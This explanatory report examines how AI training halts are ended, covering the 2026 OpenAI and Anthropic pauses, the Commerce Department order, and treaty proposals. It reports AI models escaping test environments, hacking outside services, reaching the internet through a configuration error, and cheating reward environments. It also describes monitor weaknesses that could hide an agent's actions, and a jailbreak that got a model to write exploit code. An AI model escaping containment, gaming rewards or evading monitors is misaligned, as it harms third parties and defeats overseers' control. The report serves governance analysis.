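# Ending an AI training halt: who decides, on what evidence, and how a mistaken finding is reversed

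## What it means to end an AI training halt

A conditional halt on AI training begins when a model reaches a capability level that governments or companies set in advance. Once a designated body tests the model and finds that it has reached that level, developers stop training models above a set limit. They resume when someone with the authority ends the halt or when it expires. Ending a halt raises its own questions of authority, evidence and error, separate from those involved in starting one.

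### From training run to halt

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day, and developers build them in two main stages. Pretraining is the longer and more expensive stage, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes as the one where a model learns from a body of data and acquires its basic abilities. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the developer sets the model tasks and rewards good results. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that a model learns in this second stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, among other things.

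A *halt* is a binding or agreed stop to training AI models above some limit of capability or compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model). Work below the limit carries on. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by researchers in Mint, says a developer would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond today's frontier. A fleet of that size is hard to hide, which is one reason people can talk seriously about a halt.

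A capability threshold is the line that starts the halt. It can be a practical test, such as whether a model can break into a defended computer network without help. It can also be a general measurement. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed common limits for the industry based on perplexity "and other measurements". Perplexity, as The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* explains it, concerns how well a model predicts the next token, the basic unit of text, which is a word or part of a word. For a text of *N* tokens, the logarithm of perplexity is

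$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes in full. If his logarithm is the natural one, 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means that the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about one half.

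Kaplan calls this quantity, also known as pretraining loss, an excellent research tool, partly because it helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it does not reflect what a model gains at that stage.

A halt starts only after the designated body has reviewed the test result. An evaluator measures the model and reports a result. The body then considers how large the margin of error is, whether the evaluator tested the right version of the model, and whether the test measured what the threshold is about. If the body is satisfied, it issues a *trigger finding*, the formal decision that a model has crossed the threshold that starts a halt. This finding can be wrong even when the evaluator has reported the result correctly. The halt may bind only the developer of that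 model, or every developer working above the limit.

### Lifting, reversal and expiry

In a hypothetical case, several countries have agreed that no developer may train a model to a log-perplexity below 0.70 on a sealed reference text of 100,000 words. Their scale assumes a standard way of splitting text, which divides those words into 130,000 tokens. An international board measures a model called Heron at 0.69 and issues a trigger finding, and training beyond the limit stops in all the member countries.

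The agreement also contains *release conditions*, which somebody must show have been met before the board lifts the halt. The only condition here is that a monitoring system must catch at least 95 out of 100 acts of sabotage that testers have planted in a model's work. The halt expires after twelve months unless the members vote to renew it.

Suppose first that the board measured Heron's capability correctly, and that this capability doesn't decline. After seven months its developer presents a monitor that catches 97 of the 100 planted acts, independent testers get the same result, and the board lets training resume. This is called *lifting* the halt, which means ending it because its conditions for release have been met, even though the original finding was right. The evidence is almost entirely about the monitor rather than Heron's score. Judging it requires people who know how monitoring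 can fail. For example, Heron might be able to tell a planted test from ordinary work and behave better during the test. The board was set up to measure perplexity and may have no such people, so the agreement might give the decision to a technical safety agency.

Now suppose the board was wrong about Heron. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed threshold than they are. The same could happen to Heron if its developer splits the reference text into 160,000 tokens. A log-perplexity of 0.69 per token would then add up to 110,400 over the whole text. That is about 0.85 per token on the agreed scale of 130,000 tokens, which means Heron was never near the threshold.

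In this case the developer needs a *reversal*, the withdrawal of a trigger finding because it was wrong. The evidence is a recount, which a competent statistician could do in an afternoon, and nobody has to show anything about monitoring. The board is an awkward judge because it would be ruling in public on its own mistake, after stopping an industry because of it. A separate review panel would have less reason to defend the original finding.

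*Expiry* is the end of a halt on a date fixed in advance, unless somebody renews it. If Heron did cross the threshold, the best monitor so far catches 60 of the 100 planted acts, and the members hold no vote, training still resumes after twelve months. No official has to decide anything, and the only fact to establish is the date. To renew the halt, the members would have to weigh another year of lost benefits against a danger that nobody has yet learned to control. This is a wider question than the board faced, and it is more for governments to decide than for evaluators.

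Training resumes after all three endings, so they look alike from outside, but they leave very different situations. After a lifting, a model above the threshold is in training under safeguards that passed a test, and if those safeguards later fail, there is a reason to stop again. After a reversal, the threshold still applies but has not been crossed, so no safeguards were required or shown. Expiry can leave a dangerous model in training with nothing to contain it.

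Mixing them up is therefore harmful. If the board treats its counting error as a case for lifting, Heron's developer may spend years trying to meet a condition that never applied to it, and the faulty method stays in use for the next model. The opposite confusion is worse, because governments tired of a halt might declare that the original measurement was doubtful and so release a model that did cross the line, without anyone having shown that the monitor works.

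### Four design choices

Anyone who drafts a halt has to settle who decides whether to end it, what evidence is required, what happens if no one decides, and who can challenge the result. The proposals company leaders published in November 2026 answer these questions unevenly.

The simplest arrangement is for a company that halts its own training to decide when to resume. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that in Anthropic's recent delay of a training run, the company alone decides when its safety work counts as ready, and nobody outside can audit the schedule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that takes part of that judgment away from companies. UA.News reports that he would have a regulatory agency set the capability thresholds and let the government block internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's leaders published their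 own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, but UA.News notes that they explain neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The difficulty remains if a government makes the decision. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supports giving the government this power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) because he thinks companies cannot be trusted to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest. He also thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. This applies more strongly to ending a halt than to starting one if the threshold for starting is a number and the condition for release is a judgment about safety.

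The proposals are least detailed about what somebody must show to end a halt. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects today's main auditing methods to get worse as models improve, so a developer could meet a release condition with one model and fail it with the next. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

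The stricter the condition for ending a halt, the longer the halt will last, and informed people disagree widely about how strict it should be. Amodei believes that with the right choices developers can make the risks very small, though never zero. Lifland's group would want to know "with high confidence" how to build dangerous systems safely before anyone builds them, and expects that to take many years of slowdown. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in November that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If the institute is right, nobody yet knows how to meet a strict condition. Developers could easily meet a lenient one, but doing so would be weak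 evidence that their systems are safe.

The *default* is what happens if the deciding body makes no decision: the halt either continues or lapses. The default can settle the outcome. Suppose the board's eight members split four to four on whether Heron's monitor passed its test. If the halt continues by default, Heron's developer must win over a fifth member to end it, but if it lapses, its supporters need a fifth vote to keep it. The default therefore determines which side carries the burden of proof, the duty to produce convincing evidence. It also determines whether a deadlock could mistakenly keep a safe model idle or let a dangerous one continue training.

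Two proposals from November 2026 differ on whether a restriction should expire by default. Pachocki's limit has no end date and holds until developers reach the milestone. Amodei proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the period considerably, but the restriction ends if the agency does nothing. The waiting period limits the use of a finished model and does not halt training, which may be why such a short period seems tolerable.

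Heron's developer may want to contest the trigger finding, while a rival, a neighbouring state or a group of worried citizens may want to contest a decision to lift the halt. If only the developer could appeal, the process could not correct a mistaken decision to lift the halt. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei asks that blocking decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a process also needs facts that outsiders can check. Heron's case depends entirely on how the developer splits up text, and a challenger who cannot see that cannot make a case. One possible remedy is an embedded evaluator, an independent examiner with roughly an employee's access to the company. Amodei would require every frontier developer to have one.

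### The position in December 2026

No treaty obliges anyone to stop training. The few existing measures are narrower. OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused or postponed work on their most capable models, and the United States government has ordered models withdrawn. President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, "morally binding", but it has no legal force. On 3 December its signatories met officials again and promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement that the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Internal controls concern how a company supervises its models, and the reported commitments include no shared halt to training. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries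 to agree on an AI accord in 2027.

People disagree about whether a general halt will ever happen. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Researchers writing in Mint conclude that a global pause on frontier training is feasible, and that governments could sustain it for a decade or more by controlling chip production. Anthropic said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. It argued that this would require companies in several countries to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026). Those companies would also need to agree on when to start again.

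## How the AI halts of 2026 were ended

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training in 2026 and decided for themselves when to resume. The United States government also imposed a halt that year and later lifted it, but that halt blocked users' access to two finished models and did not restrict training. None of these was the shared, binding halt that a treaty might create. They are still the closest evidence of how one would end, because each time somebody had to judge that it was safe enough to continue.

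### OpenAI in July and August

Fortune (2026) reported that in July several OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services. OpenAI first stopped part of its research by barring frontier models from running on its research computers in any job where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.

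This stop ended in stages. According to OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), engineers restored a more limited and secure way of running code "fairly quickly". They then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide whether each could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others had to wait for further changes. Countries that had agreed on a halt would probably find this hard to copy, because an inspector would have to follow a long series of small engineering decisions.

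On 7 August OpenAI separately announced that it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. The framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release. By that account, the government neither ordered the delay nor set a condition for ending it.

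The best-known halt of that summer was OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. The company described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so the public learned at the same time that it had happened and that it was over. During the pause, engineers strengthened the research environments, red-teamed them (attacked them on purpose to find weaknesses) and extended the monitoring of models to more of the company's work.

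OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It first wanted to use smaller runs to see how the model behaved, check that the safeguards worked and gather "more evidence of alignment" (that the model does what its developers intend). It restarted the large run on 28 August, as it later reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

An outsider could inspect much of the work from the two-week pause, because a job either runs on an isolated computer or it doesn't. Evidence of alignment is much harder to judge. The August post gives no figure for how much of this evidence the largest run needed, whereas the agreement in the hypothetical Heron case set a pass mark in advance. Even a close reader of the post could not have worked out on 28 August whether OpenAI had met its own condition.

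Astra's own jobs had a clearer condition for resuming. They had to run in environments that met the strictest security requirements. By 18 August some of its training and testing did, but "a significant number" of jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. Any halt needs a similar priority, because stopping safety research delays the evidence needed to end the halt.

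OpenAI's new monitoring system includes a procedure for pausing activity. Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every job in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces something concerning. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

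OpenAI's default is to stop, and whoever wants to continue bears the burden of proof. The rule is strict, though up to an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but OpenAI says people carry it out. OpenAI does not explain who may restart the activity or what they would have to show.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and says the stricter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". These costs give the company a reason to finish quickly, which makes it more important who checks the work. The August post names no outside body that approved a restart, although OpenAI wrote that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

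Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework while parts of the pause continued. The company's argument was reasonable, since it now wanted safeguards that covered training as well as release and thought the existing framework too narrow. The changes it announced in August made its rules stricter, so there is no sign that it rewrote them to restart sooner. But a company that can tighten its release conditions during a halt can also loosen them. Under a binding agreement, the developer would need someone else's consent to do either.

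### The September pause and the October restart

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company said it had contained the incident. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's own count of "11 days" for the pause. The wire copy in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which looks like an error for 20 September.

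The September incident is the best test so far of the August restarts, and the result is mixed. In August OpenAI had described new network controls, designed so that one compromised job or service could not by itself give a model unauthorised internet access. About a month later, one configuration error let a model reach the internet. A configuration error is not quite the same as a compromise, and OpenAI had only started to put the stronger requirements in place. Still, whatever convinced OpenAI in August that it could resume was not enough to keep its models contained. If OpenAI's account is right, the second part of its approach worked better, because staff noticed the problem and stopped it.

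To end the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools) try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access for frontier training.

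This is better evidence than a list of new controls, because the tests could fail and did. One result also has some outside confirmation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a flaw in a widely used data compression tool, and that the project behind the tool released updated versions after OpenAI disclosed the flaw.

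In its summary of the exercise, OpenAI reports finding no way onto the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it. This careful wording leaves open a route that takes real effort to exploit, or one that a model could use but the monitors would detect. Perhaps no honest tester could promise more, because failing to find flaws never proves that there are none. OpenAI alone made the difficult judgment of how much searching was enough.

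OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not publicly explain the decision until 23 October, so anyone who found the evidence weak could object only after the models had been training for three weeks. Its review of what its models had done since the July incident also appears to have been unfinished when training resumed. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

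METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined OpenAI's safeguards between 21 July and 11 August. Their work was a separate pilot of what an embedded evaluator might do, not a check on the restart, although they published a summary of their findings on 22 October, the day before OpenAI's explanation. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each group sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. The researchers used OpenAI's devices, and someone from the company accompanied them on site.

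METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in the monitoring, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. They had also assessed the monitoring as it existed on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. Their review is therefore a good reason to want an outside check before a restart, but it can't show whether the system in use on 1 October was sound.

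The terms of the pilot also limited what the public could learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions independently. They expect more openness in later evaluations. AI companies understandably worry that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. But if an evaluator's approval ever becomes a condition for ending a halt, other developers and governments will want to read the reasons for it.

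### Anthropic's pauses and its pretraining delay

Anthropic also stopped part of its training in the summer. It reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a setting, such as a simulated computer network, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. According to Fortune, both companies have pointed to these environments as a source of their models' misbehaviour. A model may discover that it can earn the same reward by cheating or doing something harmful as by completing the intended task.

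That diagnosis suggests testing a repaired environment before reopening it, by training a model in it and checking whether the model still cheats. Anthropic has also built an alert tool similar to OpenAI's. The tool is useful but serves a different purpose, because it catches misbehaviour after the model has learned it.

No incident prompted the company's next stop. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the two main purposes were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. Anthropic had reassigned "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving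 "over 100 more". It was also using highly restricted computing clusters, which should make its model designs harder to steal.

Amodei wrote that the delay will continue past January "if we are not satisfied" with the progress on safety and security. Under this wording, pretraining starts in January unless Anthropic decides that it is dissatisfied, so if its leaders can't agree, training will probably begin.

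Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't audit the schedule and that "Anthropic decides what satisfied means". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the standard itself and considers even the practices that Anthropic holds up as an example to the industry "woefully inadequate". If he is right, an auditor could confirm in January that Anthropic had met its own standard, and the public would still have little reason to feel safer.

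Some outside evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where it wrote that it had put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The disclosure doesn't help anyone judge whether the security work is finished.

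The prospectus also shows the pressure to end the delay. In it, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Amodei calls the extra time "very substantial in a race", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

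Anthropic has a partial reply to the complaint about auditing. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator could see when pretraining starts and judge whether the safeguards are ready. Amodei also warns against treating self-regulation by big technology companies as "a complete solution", so he calls for a law. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company made the right sacrifices in some cases and fell short in others.

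The reply is fair but incomplete, because an evaluator who can observe can't necessarily decide, and the decision in January remains Anthropic's. METR's earlier review doesn't settle the matter either. Between August and October, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding may be a reason for a delay, but METR did not assess whether the delay can safely end.

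### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June stopped deployment rather than training, by restricting who could use two finished Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It is included here because it is the only case in which someone other than the developer decided both when to stop and when to resume.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) records that the department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access.

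According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A few weeks' warning might have let it build a nationality check and keep serving Americans. In a notice to customers, Anthropic promised to restore access "as soon as possible" but gave no date.

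The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including some from rival developers and its own small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration.

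If those tests were sound, the order had kept very little from attackers, who could have used another model. That would be a reason to reverse the original finding as mistaken. Instead, the order ended after Anthropic, working with the government, trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users the next day.

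So the order ended in much the same way as a halt that is lifted after a repair, and Anthropic's account records no official ruling on whether the government had been right to impose it. This was probably the quickest resolution for both sides. Anthropic got its product back, and the department did not have to admit a mistake. But users are worse off, because the new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If the reported technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, users are putting up with this for very little benefit. The next developer to face such a report also has no precedent to cite.

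The outside check was firmer here than in any of the training pauses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. CAISI was independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", where "they" includes the old safeguards. If CAISI did hold that view of the old safeguards, its testing supports lifting the order but makes issuing it harder to justify.

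Mythos 5 came back first, although it is the more dangerous of the two models. On 26 June the government approved access for a set of US organisations. Mythos 5 probably came first because the order was about who could use the models, and a short list of known US organisations is easier to vet than the general public. A training halt could end the same way, with a few closely supervised projects resuming before everyone else. When the export controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5, so the government kept some influence over the model after the legal restriction had gone.

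Anthropic published four commitments when it announced that the order had been lifted. It will give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It will quickly report significant ways around its safeguards, along with its fixes. It will set up joint research teams and provide computing power for government testing. It will also work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. Anthropic describes these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It doesn't state that the government demanded them as a condition of lifting the order, though the timing makes an exchange plausible.

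Nobody had written down what would end the order when it began. Anthropic blames part of the trouble on the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, a jailbreak being a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. It has proposed scoring each one on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
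- how easily someone could find it

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same things. A government that used such a scale could state in advance which score would lead to an order and which score after repairs would end it. The company whose product is being scored should not do the scoring. The proposal is still a draft.

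Most of this history comes from Anthropic, and the government may have had reasons that it did not publish. Relations between the two were already bad. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, according to a timeline in The Next Web. Outsiders can't easily rule out a hidden motive when an order has no published conditions for lifting it, though the designation doesn't prove there was one.

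The table sets out the six main cases.

| What stopped | How long | Who ended it | Grounds for ending it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | OpenAI | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | None named in the August post |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI | Smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment, with no published pass mark | None named in the August post |
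| OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Break-out tests by its own agents, then repairs | METR and Redwood reviewed an earlier version of the monitoring and had not verified the fixes |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Anthropic | No published pass mark known; it reported new monitoring | METR was at the company from 12 August, studying the speed of progress |
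| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | November to January, or longer | Anthropic will decide | Anthropic must be "satisfied" with its progress on safety and security | Embedded evaluators may observe, but Anthropic decides |
| Use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (deployment, not training) | 12 to 30 June, with partial clearance on 26 June | The US government | A new classifier that blocks the reported technique | CAISI, part of the department that issued the order |

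## What proposed AI agreements say about ending a halt

Several groups have published proposals for a shared halt to AI training. The most detailed, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has exact rules for voting and withdrawal but no fixed test for ending the halt. The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people have signed, sets a test but doesn't say who would apply it.

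### The MIRI draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Some existing models were already trained with more than the upper limit, so the halt would start when the treaty took effect. It would not depend on a finding about any particular model, so there would be no such finding to reverse.

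The treaty has no end date, and the paper proposing it says the halt might have to last for decades. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs the treaty. A Coalition Technical Body runs the inspections and maintains the compute limits. The Council acts only by consensus and drops any proposal that fails to win it. Each Council member can also veto the Technical Body's decisions.

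The Council can end the halt by amending the treaty. It must send the amendment to every member country with an explanation, but the amendment needs only the Council's consensus to take effect. Other countries may recommend amendments, which the Council can ignore.

The Technical Body may change the compute limits without an amendment, unless a Council member vetoes the change. Raising the upper limit a thousandfold would lift most of the halt without formally ending it. The treaty requires an amendment for "fundamental revisions" to an article's purpose, but it doesn't specify how large a change in the limit would count as one. The Technical Body can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, and let them exceed the limit under supervision, unless a Council member vetoes the exemption.

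If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the Technical Body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If the Council deadlocked, the original limit would return. This could matter a great deal because, by one estimate the paper cites, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a run at the legal limit would produce a model that needs 27 times as much computation today. The treaty also restricts the research behind these gains, which should slow them. If it didn't slow them enough, the halt would gradually weaken unless both powers agreed to lower the limit.

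Every three years, all the member countries would meet to assess whether the treaty was achieving its purposes. They would not have to vote on whether to continue it, and if the meeting ended in disagreement, the halt would carry on.

The possible release conditions appear in the paper's explanatory text and not in the treaty's articles. Scher and colleagues suggest four:

- a strong field of alignment research with a record, over several years, of solving problems
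- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier paper from the same institute, proposes keeping a halt in place until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Leaving the technical details open is reasonable, since nobody knows what a solution to alignment will look like. But the treaty could have named a body to examine a claimed solution and report on it, instead of leaving that job to two rival governments by default.

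The treaty is clearer about single training runs. If a monitored run shows worrying capabilities, the Technical Body can pause it, and the run stays stopped until that body "deems it safe" to continue. Read literally, though, the veto also covers pause orders, so the United States could cancel an order against an American run. This may be unintended, and an actual treaty would need to rule it out.

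A country can leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must give up or permanently disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

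Leaving the agreement is therefore not a lawful way to resume training, but that might not stop a great power. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They also concede that leaders might one day weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they chose to scrap it, the halt would end because they feared a rival, whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

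### Plan A and the hardwired pause

Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would slow AI development for many years without relying mainly on a complete stop. *AI 2040* presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They hold AI at about the level of top human experts for the first half of that decade, then keep a formal pause until 2040 while researchers improve alignment and safety.

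Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A, at its simplest, as an arms control deal. The two countries jointly regulate frontier development so that both can take the time to become confident that their systems are safe. Development therefore speeds up only when both sides are confident, which presumably means that each government must be satisfied. This happens in 2040 in the story, but that year is not an expiry date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that one of the planners spoke more loosely of "maybe a decade or so".

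Plan A would give the two governments more shared evidence than most arms control deals do. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that train frontier models would have to publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Scientists in both countries could check the same work, though they might still disagree about what it proves. Neither government could easily base its case on secret results.

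The main deterrent to breaking the deal is that each side could destroy the other's computing power if the other defected, which Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls "mutually assured compute destruction". As in the MIRI draft, a country that withdraws can't expect to train AI without interference.

The AI Futures Project has also described how a pause by the United States alone might end. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate a deal such as Plan A or the MIRI treaty. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a temporary pause as a stopgap until the government has other measures in place that allow training to resume. One way to enforce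 the pause is to require companies to use all their computing power for inference, which means running finished models.

Neither case requires anyone to show that alignment has succeeded. In the first, China's leaders could end the American pause by refusing to negotiate. Lifland's group accepts this because it thinks the alternative is to lose the race to a government that won't slow down. The pause would still have gained some time, but training would resume under the competitive pressure it was supposed to remove.

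A third proposal relies on hardware. In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that under the proposal chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Holliday called this a "temporary but durable" stop that might last ten years.

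Fithian, Holliday and a colleague also wrote the Mint article on how long governments could sustain a pause. Their estimate of a decade or more depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient, because more efficient training needs fewer chips, which makes cheating easier to hide. Alignment research would need the same amount of time only by coincidence. The article names no body to end the pause and no safety test that would justify ending it.

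Once the old chips had gone out of use, a government that wanted to resume training would first need new ones, so training would stay stopped for a while even if the agreement collapsed. Until then, the pause would depend on trust in the inspections. Fithian told Nautilus that each government would want to pause only if it could verify that the other was pausing too. If inspectors lost access, either side might treat the deal as over.

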